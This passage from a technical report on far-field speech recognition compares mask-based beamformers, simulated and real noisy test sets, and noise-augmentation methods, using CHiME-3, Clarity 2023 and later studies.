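the ratio of speech to noise in the output. Nothing in this ratio fixes the loudness of the voice, so the beamformer may boost some frequencies and weaken others. A second filter corrects this. The team trained the network only on simulated speech, for which the correct mask is known, and retrained the GMM recogniser on the beamformed speech.

| Front end | Development: real | Simulated | Test: real | Simulated |
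|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 18.71 | 33.23 | 21.59 |
| GEV | 10.42 | 10.20 | 16.47 | 11.16 |
| GEV, more varied noise levels in training | 10.40 | 9.61 | 15.92 | 10.53 |
| The same, with corrected loudness | 9.92 | 8.88 | 14.65 | 9.75 |

The complete front end removed 56% of the errors on real test speech and 55% on simulated test speech. The error rate on real speech was still about 1.5 times that on simulated speech, as it had been without the beamformer.

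Simulated data worked for training the network, even though they had given misleading results for the directional beamformer. They probably worked because the network learned from the strength of the sound at each frequency and moment, which the simulation reproduces well. The simulation gets the phase differences between microphones wrong, but the method uses phase differences only later, when the beamformer estimates the covariances from the recording it is processing. *Neural Network based Spectral Mask Estimation for Acoustic Beamforming* (Heymann, 2016) accordingly lists independence from the microphone layout among the method's advantages.

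### Where masks still look too good

Mask-based beamforming does not always improve recognition of real speech as much as simulated speech. Hori and colleagues compared BeamformIt with mask-based MVDR and GEV beamformers, using recognisers trained on unprocessed noisy speech. With the recogniser trained on microphone 5, the mask-based MVDR beamformer reduced the WER on simulated test speech from BeamformIt's 14.23% to 6.44%. On real test speech, the two were practically equal, at 14.86% and 14.81%.

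The researchers then improved the recogniser with a stronger language model and training speech from all six microphones. On simulated speech, the MVDR beamformer was still far ahead, with a WER of 2.83% against 7.63%. On real speech, it was now behind, and the scores by place show where it lost:

| Place, real test speech | BeamformIt, standard features | Mask-based MVDR, standard features | Mask-based MVDR, alternative features |
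|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10.60 | 18.86 | 10.62 |
| Café | 7.36 | 6.09 | 5.04 |
| Pedestrian area | 5.94 | 4.32 | 3.38 |
| Street junction | 7.02 | 6.07 | 4.59 |
| Average | 7.73 | 8.83 | 5.91 |

With standard features, the MVDR beamformer was better everywhere except on the bus, where it made almost 80% more errors. The GEV beamformer had nearly the same problem on the bus, with a WER of 18.73%. Faulty microphones probably did not cause this, because both systems did equally badly even though the MVDR system excluded unreliable channels and the GEV system used every channel.

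The last column uses the same beamformer but replaces the recogniser's standard input features with ones modelled on the hair cells of the inner ear. This change alone removed 44% of the errors on the bus, so the beamformed signal must still have contained much of the information needed to recognise the words. Hori and colleagues suggest that the beamformer distorted the remaining background noise in real recordings, so the sound differed from the unprocessed speech used to train the recogniser. The hair-cell features were less affected by this difference, but they were not better in general, since with BeamformIt they gave a slightly higher WER than the standard features.

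Heymann's results on real test speech were more favourable to masks. With a newer version of the organisers' recogniser, the WER was 12.79% with BeamformIt and 7.45% with the mask-based beamformer. How much a front end helps thus depends on the recogniser that follows it.

### Training targets that are too clean

Some neural front ends compute a new filter for every frame instead of using fixed weights for a whole sentence. One CHiME-3 system built such a filter from a network's estimates of the strength of speech and noise at every frequency and moment. The network's training target is the speech contained in each noisy recording. Engineers know this speech exactly for simulated recordings, but for real ones they have only a noisy estimate from the headset signal.

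The team found that training this network on real speech alone gave better results on real speech than training on real and simulated speech together, although it left less than a fifth of the training sentences. The obvious conclusion would be that the simulated recordings were too unrealistic. Vincent and colleagues suspected the targets instead, and tested this with a closely related system. They kept the simulated recordings but replaced their clean targets with targets estimated by the same least-squares method as for real speech. The GMM recogniser, retrained on the output each time, had these error rates:

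| Training data for the front end | Development: real | Simulated | Test: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and simulated with clean targets | 13.47 | 11.08 | 26.31 | 14.49 |
| Real, and simulated with estimated targets | 12.46 | 10.19 | 23.85 | 13.49 |
| Real only | 11.97 | 11.78 | 22.24 | 16.24 |

Changing the targets lowered the WER on real test speech from 26.31% to 23.85%. This reduction is 60% of the difference between the first and last rows. The noisy recordings were identical, so their lack of realism cannot explain this reduction. The less accurate targets even improved the results on simulated speech.

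Vincent and colleagues suggest that noisier targets lead to smoother masks, which distort the speech less. They also attribute the remaining difference to the targets, because the estimated targets were still cleaner for simulated than for real speech. Another possible reason is that the targets in the first row were inconsistent. Similar noisy recordings had clean targets if they were simulated and noisy ones if they were real, so the network had to learn two tasks at once. Training on simulated speech alone, once with clean and once with estimated targets, would separate the two explanations. If estimated targets still gave better results, inconsistency could not be the reason.

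Clean targets do not harm every neural front end. Heymann's network learned from perfectly clean speech, and with the same type of recogniser its WER on real test speech was 14.65%, compared with 22.24 to 26.31% in the last table. A GEV beamformer uses the network's mask only to calculate averages over a sentence, so errors in single frames matter less than in a filter that changes from frame to frame.

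Another option is to create better targets for real speech. *Improved MVDR Beamforming Using LSTM Speech Models to Clean Spatial Clustering Masks* (2020) uses the headset signal only to determine when and at which frequencies the person is speaking. A mask-based beamformer then extracts the target from the tablet's microphones. This avoids the headset's different sound but cannot remove recording faults. Drude, Heymann and Haeb-Umbach (2019), in *Unsupervised training of neural mask-based beamforming*, train without clean targets, so they can use real recordings.

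### Checks for a front end tuned on simulated speech

- Compare the front end with no processing and with delay-and-sum, on both real and simulated speech. Compare the percentage of errors removed, since the starting error rates may differ. A reduction of 42% on simulated speech and 3% on real speech, as with the MVDR beamformer above, is a clear warning.
- Test with a fixed recogniser first and a retrained one second. If the front end helps only before retraining, the processed training speech probably no longer resembles real processed speech.
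- Pass the speech and the noise through the finished filter separately, which is possible with simulated recordings because both parts are known. Report how much of each remains. A single SNR figure can hide a weakened voice if the noise has fallen even more.
- Disturb the simulated voice on purpose. Add a weak reflection, then a 3 dB difference between microphones, then a small error in the talker's position, and recalculate the scores each time. If a small change undoes most of the improvement, the front end depends on conditions that real speech will not meet.
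- Look at each place separately. The average for the mask-based MVDR beamformer hid an improvement in three places and a large loss on the bus.
- For a neural front end, train one version with clean targets and one with estimated targets before blaming the simulated recordings themselves.
- Try more than one device and recogniser. Boeddeker, Erdogan and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Practical Aspects of Neural Mask-Based Beamforming for Far-Field Speech Recognition*, tested their mask-based front end with different recording hardware, microphone layouts and acoustic models.
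- Keep a second set of real recordings with other talkers for the final decision. On the real development set, Hori and colleagues' mask-based MVDR beamformer with standard features narrowly beat BeamformIt, with a WER of 3.73% against 3.99%. On the real test set, it lost by 8.83% to 7.73%.

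## Whether simulated tests predict results on real recordings

A simulated test that gets the error rate wrong can still be useful if it ranks competing systems correctly. It failed to do so for the supplied MVDR beamformer, which performed very well on simulated speech but made most results on real speech worse. CHiME-3 gives an idea of how common such failures are, because each team entered a complete recogniser and had to run the same system on both the real and the simulated test sets.

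### The CHiME-3 entries

The 2015 results table by Barker and colleagues has both scores for 25 entries and the baseline. Some entries did about equally well in both conditions, while others did not:

| Entry | Simulated WER (%) | Real WER (%) | Real ÷ simulated | Place on simulated speech | Place on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshioka and colleagues (NTT) | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
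| Pang and Zhu | 6.1 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 2 | 15 (shared) |
| Baby and colleagues | 6.9 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 6 | 22 |
| Hori and colleagues | 8.6 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 12 (shared) | 2 |
| Prudnikov and colleagues | 13.8 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 17 | 15 (shared) |
| Bagchi and colleagues | 21.0 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 23 | 17 |

NTT's system had the best score on simulated speech and also made the fewest errors on real speech. Pang and Zhu's system had the next-best simulated score, but it made 57% more errors on real speech than Hori's.

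Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an entry's two ranks and n the number of entries, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For the 25 entries, the squared rank differences add up to 987, which gives a correlation of 1 − 5,922 / 15,600 = 0.62. Baby's entry alone contributes 256 to the sum. Without it, the correlation is 0.72.

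The agreement is easier to interpret in pairs. Suppose someone compares two entries and takes the one with the lower simulated WER. Leaving out ties, that choice is also the better one on real speech in 214 of 296 pairs, or 72%. How often it is right depends heavily on how far apart the two simulated scores are:

| Simulated WER of the two entries | Pairs | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| One below 10%, the other above 13% | 143 | 137 (96%) |
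| NTT's 4.5% against an entry between 6 and 10% | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Both between 6 and 10% | 102 | 44 (43%) |
| Both above 13% | 36 | 18 (50%) |

The simulated test separated strong entries from weak ones very well, and all six mistakes in the first row involve Baby's system. But it ranked entries of similar strength no better than chance. Barker and colleagues also found no significant correlation in the cluster between 6 and 10%. The rank correlation for the 15 entries in that cluster is −0.21. With so few entries, it would have to reach about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative value is little evidence of an inverse relationship.

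Part of the problem is that these 15 systems were hard to rank by any test. Their WERs on real test speech mostly lie between 9 and 14%, and a change of talkers can easily reorder systems with similar scores. The 2016 analysis by Barker and colleagues allows a check, because it also gives WERs on the real development set for 24 of the entries. Across these 24, the rank correlation with real test scores is 0.71 for the real development scores and 0.59 for the simulated test scores. In the cluster between 6 and 10%, the correlation for the real development scores is only 0.39, which is not significant either.

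Simulated speech was therefore a somewhat worse predictor of real test results than real speech from other talkers, but real speech was far from perfect. The entry by Ma and colleagues had the third-lowest WER on the real development set, at 5.5%, but came 18th on the real test set, with 18.6%. The comparison may understate how well real speech predicts results, since teams had tuned their systems on the development set and some may have overfitted to it.

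### Why the organisers' two analyses disagree

Barker and colleagues concluded in 2015 that results from simulated tests should be treated with caution, because for many systems they would give an extremely optimistic estimate of performance on real speech. Two years later, Vincent and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the 2015 paper, were much more favourable. They found that methods that reduced errors on simulated speech generally reduced them on real speech by a similar proportion, except for MVDR beamforming and a few trained components.

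Both conclusions fit the data because they concern different comparisons. Barker and colleagues compared complete systems from different teams, whereas Vincent and colleagues mostly looked at what happened when one team changed one component. Five acoustic models that the NTT team tested on unprocessed speech are a good example:

| Acoustic model | Real WER (%) | Simulated WER (%) | Real ÷ simulated |
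|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network, 4 hidden layers | 23.05 | 16.68 | 1.38 |
| Plain neural network, 10 hidden layers | 21.05 | 14.51 | 1.45 |
| Convolutional network, 2 layers | 20.02 | 14.17 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional network, 3 layers | 19.21 | 13.34 | 1.44 |
| "Network in network", a more elaborate convolutional design | 18.47 | 12.81 | 1.44 |

The models rank in the same order on real and simulated speech. From the first model to the last, errors fell by 20% on real speech and 23% on simulated speech. Hori's team also tested five sets of input features after beamforming with BeamformIt. Their order was again the same, with total error reductions of 26% on real speech and 32% on simulated speech. In both experiments the improvement was slightly larger on simulated speech, but choosing by the simulated results would have given the right choice every time.

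The ratio in the last column explains the disagreement. If a system's real WER is k times its simulated WER, system A beats system B on real speech whenever

k(A) × simulated WER(A) < k(B) × simulated WER(B).

When two versions have nearly the same k, it cancels out and the simulated scores rank them correctly. Among the five acoustic models, k varied by only 5%. Among the 15 contest entries with simulated WERs between 6 and 10%, simulated WER varied by a factor of 1.6, but k varied by a factor of more than three, from 1.1 for Hori's system to 3.3 for Baby's. For these entries, the differences in k therefore outweighed the differences in simulated WER.

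The front end probably accounts for much of the variation in k. Hori's and Prudnikov's teams used delay-and-sum or related beamformers, and Bagchi's team separated the talker from the noise with a method that estimates the voice's path from the recording. All three had a k near or below 1. The organisers' neural network, which used the supplied MVDR beamformer, had a k of 3.0, close to that of Baby's system. But the entries differed in many other ways, and nobody has swapped their front ends to test whether k changes.

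A few components behaved differently on real and simulated speech for reasons that Vincent and colleagues could not explain. Tachioka's team added input features from a small neural network trained to identify speech sounds. These features lowered the WER on simulated speech but not on real speech, whichever front end the team used. Fujita's team used only real development speech to train a method for choosing between the words proposed by several recognisers. The method helped on real speech but hurt on simulated speech, so a team with only a simulated test would have discarded a useful component.

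The contest rules also affect how far the CHiME-3 results generalise. Teams knew that real speech would decide the ranking, and they were not allowed to tune a separate system for the simulated half, so they had good reason to drop anything that helped only on simulated speech. In a contest ranked on simulated speech they would have kept it, and the simulated scores would probably have overstated performance on real speech even more. It is harder to guess whether the ranking would have been less reliable. If every team had adopted the same beamformer that helped only on simulated speech, all the scores might have been too good by a similar factor, and the order might have changed little.

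### The 2023 Clarity challenge

A later contest on hearing aids produced a much larger drop. *Overview of the 2023 ICASSP SP Clarity Challenge* (Cox, Barker and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as helping a hearing aid user follow one talker in a living room, with up to three competing sources of speech, music or household noise, while the user's head turns. Seven teams submitted nine systems. The score was the average of computed measures of intelligibility and sound quality, each running from 0 to 1.

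The organisers prepared two test sets. For the simulated one, they filtered studio speech and noise with impulse responses calculated from a geometric model of a room. For the measured one, ten actors stood in a real room and spoke to a microphone at the listener's position. The organisers later recorded the competing sounds from a loudspeaker and mixed them with the speech by computer. The actors did not speak in noise, so the measured set is still simulated noisy speech as defined here, although the room acoustics are real.

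| System | Score on simulated set | Score on measured set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.197 | 0.149 |
| E28 | 0.653 | 0.022 |
| E28d (E28 with additional data) | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| E14 | 0.606 | 0.201 |
| E30 | 0.522 | 0.208 |

The best improvement over the baseline shrank from 0.496 on the simulated set to 0.059 on the measured set. E28d, which ranked first on the simulated set, came third on the measured set, and E30 rose from sixth to first. The additional data in E28 seemed to bring a modest improvement on the simulated set, from 0.653 to 0.693, but on the measured set the version without the additional data scored far below the baseline.

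Cox and colleagues had not established the cause by publication, but they considered three explanations most likely. The distant microphone added electronic noise, which started at different times from the noises in the training data. The measured recordings captured the direction of sounds much more coarsely than the simulation did, which made it harder to use direction to separate the talker from the noise. And the calculated impulse responses differed from those of the real room. Cox and colleagues also mentioned that people speak differently to a distant microphone than to a close one in a studio.

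The directional information was coarse because of the microphone the organisers used in place of a hearing aid. A real hearing aid would not have this fault, so the measured scores may understate performance in real use, while the simulated scores overstated it. The organisers planned to record their next test set with real hearing aid microphones.

### Newer comparisons

The most favourable recent evidence comes from single-microphone recognition. In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recognisers on simulated and real one-microphone speech from CHiME-4. Thirteen used WavLM, a network pretrained on speech. All 14 had higher WERs on the simulated speech, but they ranked in almost the same order on both kinds, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the systems had much in common, including their training data,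 and their simulated WERs ranged widely, from 8.2 to 25.1%. Rankings are more likely to agree under these conditions than when systems from different teams have similar scores.

Even here, simulated test scores did not show that adding a noise-removal network called TF-GridNet to one WavLM recogniser would make it worse on real speech. The network raised WER on real test speech from 6.8 to 8.2% but hardly changed it on simulated test speech (11.0% before, 11.2% after). Development-set scores would not have revealed the problem either, since the same network removed 27% of the errors on that set's simulated half and 37% on its real half.

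With several microphones, simulated and real results are less certain to agree. *RealMAN* (2024), which presents a collection of live microphone-array recordings, varied the microphone positions during training to make networks less dependent on exact positions. This helped a lot on simulated test data but only slightly on real data.

Better room simulation can remove one source of error. Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, measured 72 impulse responses in two rooms and recreated them with three simulators. They then ran two dereverberation methods and a network that estimates a talker's distance. Scores from a simulator that solves the wave equation correlated with scores from the measured rooms at 0.73 to 0.92, compared with 0.10 to 0.56 for a simple ray tracer. The ray tracer also had cruder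 data on the loudspeaker and wall materials, so the two simulators differed in more than their method of calculation. All four researchers work for Treble, which makes the wave-based simulator.

In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to speech recognition. They filtered the same dry speech with measured and simulated impulse responses of one office. Across 15 recognisers, the average WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. Individual recognisers' WERs were between 2.5 points lower and 2.8 points higher with the measured responses than with the simulated ones. With the measured responses, WERs ranged from 20 to 45% across recognisers, so such differences could change the order of recognisers with similar WERs but not make a good recogniser look bad. Most of these researchers also work for Treble. The experiment tests only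 the simulation of the room and leaves out everything that changes when people speak in noise.

*FFASR* shows why a simulated test is better than none. The 15 recognisers had similar WERs on dry speech without noise, between 3.8 and 5.4%, but their WERs ranged from 28.4 to 57.0% in simulated rooms with loud noise.

Speech enhancement contests now often use both simulated and real recordings. The final test of the 2024 URGENT challenge had 500 of each, according to *ARECHO* (2025), a paper on predicting speech quality. Listeners rated 23 systems on equal numbers of each kind. The *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) also divided its final test equally. Listeners are important in these contests because many automatic quality measures require a clean original, which real recordings lack. Speech recognition can be tested on real recordings without one, since scoring it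 requires only a correct transcript.

### When a small real test set is necessary

A simulated test is enough to choose between versions of one recogniser that share a front end, if the lead is larger than the likely variation in k. For acoustic models like NTT's, a relative lead of 10% would have been large enough. A simulated test is also enough to discard systems that are far behind, since nearly every such decision in CHiME-3 would have been right.

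Developers need real recordings when they change the front end, add a new kind of trained component or compare similarly scoring systems from different suppliers. They also need them to estimate how many errors users will see, because k is unknown until someone measures it. A practical routine is to measure k once on a small real set, tune on simulated speech, and measure k again after each major change. Similarly, *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), a study of how speech enhancement errors affect recognition, did its detailed analysis on simulated speech, where speech and noise are known separately, then checked the findings on CHiME-3's real test recordings.

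The real set can be fairly small. With 1,320 real utterances, Vincent and colleagues could detect differences of about 0.7 points between recognisers. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of utterances, so a quarter as many, about 330, should be enough to detect differences of about 1.4 points between similar recognisers, at least for the talkers in the set. That would have been more than enough to show that Hori's system, at 9.1%, was better than Pang and Zhu's, at 14.3%. Ideally, 20 talkers rather than four would read the 330 sentences.

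## What training on artificially mixed noise gains, and where it stops

Developers use simulated noisy speech to train recognisers as well as to test them. This is a form of data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its recordings. The copies need no new transcripts, so adding noise is an inexpensive way to prepare a recogniser for conditions missing from the original recordings. Augmented training greatly reduces errors on real noisy speech, but in live meetings and school lessons, training on recordings from the setting itself reduced errors considerably further.

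### Building noisy training speech

Ko and colleagues wrote a procedure for Kaldi, an open toolkit for building recognisers, that makes a good template. For each training recording, the program does the following:

1. It picks a room at random, then an impulse response from that room, and filters the speech with it.
2. It decides at random whether to add point-source noises, which come from one spot in the room, as a ringing phone does. Longer recordings receive more of them.
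3. It filters each of these noises with another impulse response from the same room, scales it to a random SNR and inserts it at a random moment.
4. It decides at random whether to add background noise recorded in that room, again at a random SNR.

Ko and colleagues drew each SNR from 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB with equal probability. Each SNR applies to a single noise, so the combined SNR is lower where noises overlap. For example, three overlapping noises at 10 dB each give a combined SNR of 10 − 10 × log10(3), or about 5.2 dB.

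Training noises should resemble those of the intended use and be varied enough that the recogniser cannot memorise them. To check this, developers can keep some kinds of noise out of the training set and test on them. A much higher WER with these held-out noises than with familiar ones means that the selection is too narrow. *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a study of Sundanese and Javanese, tested Whisper with eight held-out classes of background sound.

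The SNR range should cover the levels that users will meet, including quiet ones, but its exact centre may not matter much. In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) trained a speech translation system with noise at average SNRs of 0, 10 or 20 dB, varying their other settings evenly across the three. For translation from English into Hindi, the average WER on noisy test speech was 45.1% after training around 0 dB and 44.6% after training around 10 or 20 dB. For German, it was 58.0% at all three levels. If the training range is too narrow, WER rises sharply just outside it, so the test needs some speech above and below the training levels.

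Impulse responses help if people will speak at a distance from the microphone, but can do harm if the test speech has little echo. Adding them raised Patel and colleagues' WER on noisy speech from 45.9 to 48.0%. The speech and the noise also need to sound as if they came from the same room. Attia, Liu and Espy Wilson (2025), in *RealClass*, used simulated classroom echoes and simulated children's babble to prepare a recogniser for school lessons. On real lessons, the WER was 33.5% with the echoes alone, 32.5% with the babble alone and 32.8% with both. They suspect combining them did not help because the babble already carried the echo of its own simulated room. Ko's procedure avoids this problem by taking every impulse response in a mixture from one room.

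The last choice is what share of the recordings to add noise to. The Baidu researchers settled on 40%, having found that too much noise made training difficult and that with too little the recogniser performed poorly at low SNRs. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, shares from 30 to 80% gave WERs of 45.7 to 46.9% on noisy speech, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

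Leaving no clean speech in the training data is riskier. Ko and colleagues compared training on reverberant speech alone with training on equal parts of reverberant and clean speech, keeping the total amount of training constant. Without clean speech, the WER was slightly lower on distant speech (39.3% against 40.4%) but higher on telephone speech (16.4% against 14.9%), where it also exceeded the 15.4% of a recogniser trained without augmentation. Similarly, in *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the WER on the wearer speaking alone rose from 6.30% to 7.20% when every training utterance contained a bystander's voice. Testing on clean speech can therefore reveal excessive augmentation.

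### The gains on CHiME-3

| Recogniser | Training speech | Real development WER (%) | Real test WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | Clean | 55.7 | 79.8 |
| GMM | Real and simulated noisy | 18.7 | 33.2 |
| Neural network, stronger language model | Real noisy only | 13.54 | 25.84 |
| Neural network, stronger language model | Real and simulated noisy | 9.63 | 18.91 |

The first two rows come from Barker and colleagues, the others from Vincent and colleagues. All four recognisers transcribed speech from microphone 5.

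Replacing clean training speech with noisy speech removed 58% of the GMM recogniser's errors on real test speech and 66% on simulated test speech. Before the change, the recogniser got four words in five wrong on the real test set, so the benefit is clear. But the noisy training set also includes 1,600 live sentences, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the 7,138 simulated ones.

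The neural network results come closer to isolating it. Adding the simulated sentences to the live ones removed 27% of the errors on real test speech. The reduction was 23 to 30% with the other forward-facing microphones, each used for both training and testing, but only 10% with the rear-facing microphone.

Heymann's team dropped all the live noisy sentences from the training data of a GMM recogniser. According to Vincent and colleagues, this raised the WER by only a relative 3% on real development speech and 4% on real test speech.

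These two results don't show that simulated sentences are more useful for training than live ones, because the simulated part of the training set is much larger and has many more speakers. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of sentences and speakers, for example 1,600 live sentences from four people against 1,600 simulated ones from four people. Vincent and colleagues' review of the contest contains no such experiment.

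The simulated sentences also made the recogniser less dependent on which microphone recorded the training speech. Training on live sentences from the rear-facing microphone alone gave a WER of 20.23% on live development speech from microphone 5, compared with 13.54% after training on microphone 5 itself. With simulated sentences added, the WERs fell to 9.73% and 9.63%. The gap probably shrank because the simulated voice is as strong at the rear-facing microphone as at the others, whereas a live voice is weaker there.

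Few contest teams remixed the simulated training speech. Heymann's and Wang's teams added copies of each sentence at different noise levels, which consistently improved results on both real and simulated speech. The NTT team also improved its results by training on each microphone's signal separately. Sivasankaran's team used a neural network to generate artificial input features rather than audio, and saw no improvement.

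The MVDR system that did better without simulated sentences is the only known exception. Developers should therefore check that augmented and real speech still resemble each other after the front end processes them.

### More speech with the same noise

The Baidu researchers measured how much the amount of training speech matters. They trained one recogniser design on random samples of their English data, from 1% to all of it, and tested each version on one regular and one noisy development set.

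| Hours of training speech | Regular WER (%) | Noisy WER (%) | Difference (points) | Noisy ÷ regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 | 21.7 | 1.74 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 | 9.2 | 1.67 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 | 8.8 | 1.75 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 | 6.4 | 1.67 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 | 5.1 | 1.61 |

Training on a hundred times as much speech of the same kind removed about three quarters of the errors on the noisy set and nearly as large a share on the regular set, so noisy speech still caused roughly 60% more errors than regular speech. The researchers did not repeat the series without augmentation, so the table cannot show how much the added noise contributed. They suspected that the variety of speakers, places and microphones matters as much as the number of hours, but lacked the labels to test this.

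The Baidu figures also help with the unequal CHiME-3 training sets. The researchers put the reduction in errors at about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. If that rate applied to CHiME-3, going from 8,738 sentences to the 1,600 live ones would multiply the WER by

0.6^(−log10(8,738 / 1,600)) ≈ 1.46.

The observed factor was 1.37 (25.84 / 18.91). Going from 8,738 sentences to the 7,138 simulated ones would raise the WER by about 5%, and Heymann's team observed 3 to 4%. The estimate is rough, because the Baidu recogniser had a different design and far more data. Still, the difference in the amount of speech could alone explain both CHiME-3 results, so they do not show whether training on a live sentence improves a recogniser more than training on a simulated one.

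### Measured and simulated rooms

Developers need impulse responses to add echo, but measuring them in many rooms is laborious. Ko and colleagues tested whether calculated responses could replace measured ones. They took 300 hours of telephone conversations, tripled the data by adding copies at different speeds, and filtered it with either 325 measured responses or 20,000 calculated ones. The calculated responses came from 200 imaginary rooms, each a simple box with walls of one material, and lacked the rich late echo of real rooms.

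The test speech consisted of a set of ordinary telephone calls and five hours of real recordings from the ASpIRE contest, made at a distance from the talkers.

| Training speech | Distant speech WER (%) | Telephone WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Clean, and filtered with calculated responses | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean, and filtered with measured responses | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| The same, with background noise from the measured rooms | 35.9 | 15.2 |
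| Calculated responses and point-source noises | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Measured responses and point-source noises | 34.7 | 15.1 |
| Both kinds of response and point-source noises | 34.3 | 15.0 |

Without noise, measured responses had a 1.8-point advantage over calculated ones. With point-source noises, the advantage shrank to a negligible 0.2 points, possibly because noise covers the faint end of the echo, where calculated responses are least accurate. This finding applies to recognisers that use a single microphone. With a beamformer, small errors in the path from mouth to microphone can matter much more, as the MVDR results showed.

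Most of the gain came from filtering the speech to add echo, which alone lowered the WER on distant speech by up to 17.7 points. Adding point-source noises lowered it by another 3.9 points. The gain persisted with more training data. A recogniser trained on about 5,100 hours of speech augmented with calculated responses and point-source noises had a WER of 27.0%, compared with 40.9% for one trained on clean speech.

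Augmentation helped much less when the training set already contained real distant speech. Ko and colleagues also tested it on AMI, a collection of meetings recorded with headsets and distant microphones. A recogniser trained on recordings from one distant microphone had a WER of 45.2% on distant test speech. Adding artificially reverberated copies of the headset recordings to the training set lowered this to 42.6%, a relative reduction of 6%.

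### Recorded, generated and generic noise

Patel and colleagues compared kinds of noise using the same amount of speech, 50 hours, each time they trained a model. They trained two large pretrained models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, to translate spoken English into written Hindi. They used Gaussian noise, which is a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies, pink noise, which is a deeper hiss, recordings from 12 kinds of real places, and simulated recordings. The simulator matched the average spectrum of real recordings and added slow changes in level, short bursts, chatter and sometimes echo.

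| Noise added in training | SeamlessM4T WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian | 44.7 | 62.7 |
| Pink | 43.1 | 57.0 |
| Recorded | 42.9 | 55.6 |
| Simulator | 42.2 | 55.5 |

These percentages measure differences from a reference translation, so they are not comparable with the WERs of transcripts. Training with Gaussian noise gave worse results than training with no added noise, and pink noise made almost no difference. Recorded and generated noise helped both models slightly and about equally. A developer without recordings from every place where the system will be used might therefore generate some of the noise, although the simulator still needs some recordings to imitate.

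The evidence for robustness in real noise is weaker than it looks. Patel and colleagues call one of their test conditions "real noise", but they made it by mixing clean speech with recordings from the background-noise collection DEMAND, which this report counts as simulated noisy speech. They also do not say which test condition the table covers. It may be clean speech, because the table's best SeamlessM4T score matches the 42.2% that the simulator's best settings achieved on clean speech in a later experiment, rather than the 43.7% they achieved on noisy speech. The recorded training noise and the simulator's models also came from DEMAND, and Patel and colleagues do not describe keeping the training and test noises separate.

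Their experiments with the simulator's components have a similar weakness. Adding chatter lowered the WER on noisy speech from 46.4 to 45.0%, but it lowered the WER on clean speech by as much, from 44.5 to 43.1%. This suggests that the chatter improved training in general rather than making the recognizer particularly resistant to background voices.

### Tests on live recordings

Two studies from 2025 scored augmented recognisers on people speaking in real settings, and both had real training recordings for comparison.

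In *LOTUSDIS*, Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025) recorded Thai office conversations simultaneously with near microphones, 12 to 15 centimetres from the talkers' mouths, and distant ones, two, three and ten metres away. They then trained a Thai version of Whisper on recordings from different microphones.

| Training speech | Near WER (%) | Distant WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None from these meetings | 37.0 | 81.6 |
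| Near microphone | 20.8 | 79.5 |
| Near microphone, with parts of the spectrum masked at random | 21.4 | 67.2 |
| Near microphone, with measured room responses and noise | 20.2 | 65.4 |
| Device at three metres | 28.0 | 54.9 |
| All microphones | 21.6 | 49.5 |

Augmenting the near recordings with room responses and noise lowered the distant WER by 14.2 points without any loss on near speech. Training on recordings from the device at three metres lowered the distant WER by 24.7 points. Both recognisers were trained on the same conversations, with the same talkers, words and way of speaking, so the difference must come from the room and the devices, which the augmentation only partly imitated.

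Training on real distant speech also worked better for a device that was not in the training data. On speech from ten metres, the WER was 69.9% after training on speech from three metres and 89.3% after training on augmented near speech.

The masking result suggests that such gains may not come entirely from acoustic realism. Masking hides random parts of the training sound, so the recogniser has to rely on the rest. It contains no information about rooms or noise, yet it produced most of the improvement that room responses and noise did. If the augmented recogniser had been compared only with an unaugmented one, the whole gain would have seemed to come from acoustic realism.

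Attia and colleagues tested on recordings of four real mathematics lessons. They trained on 313 hours of online lectures and children talking to a tutoring program, with simulated classroom echo and babble added. After they switched to a recogniser that had already learned from untranscribed lessons, training on this simulated material gave a WER of 26.2%. Training on 13 real lessons, about ten hours, gave 21.1%, and combining real and simulated material gave 20.0%.

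Training on the real lessons therefore improved the recogniser more than training on about thirty times as much simulated speech. The real lessons came from the same collection as the test lessons and differed from the simulated ones in vocabulary and teaching style as well as acoustics, so the 5-point difference does not reflect unrealistic noise alone. Adding the simulated speech still helped, but the final gain of 1.1 points comes from four classrooms and might not hold in others.

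### What noise mixing does not change

Adding noise to a quiet recording does not change the voice, so it cannot supply the Lombard speech that was missing from the plain training set in Marxer and colleagues' booth experiment.

Artificial mixing also leaves out the effects of the device. Phones and call systems alter the voice and the noise together, often by compressing loud sounds. Suppose a compressor turns every 2.5 dB above a threshold into 1 dB. If the noise in the pauses is at the threshold and the speech is 20 dB above it, the speech ends up only 8 dB above the noise. Adding noise to a finished studio recording cannot reproduce this, so the developer has to apply the compression after mixing, which requires knowing roughly what the device does.

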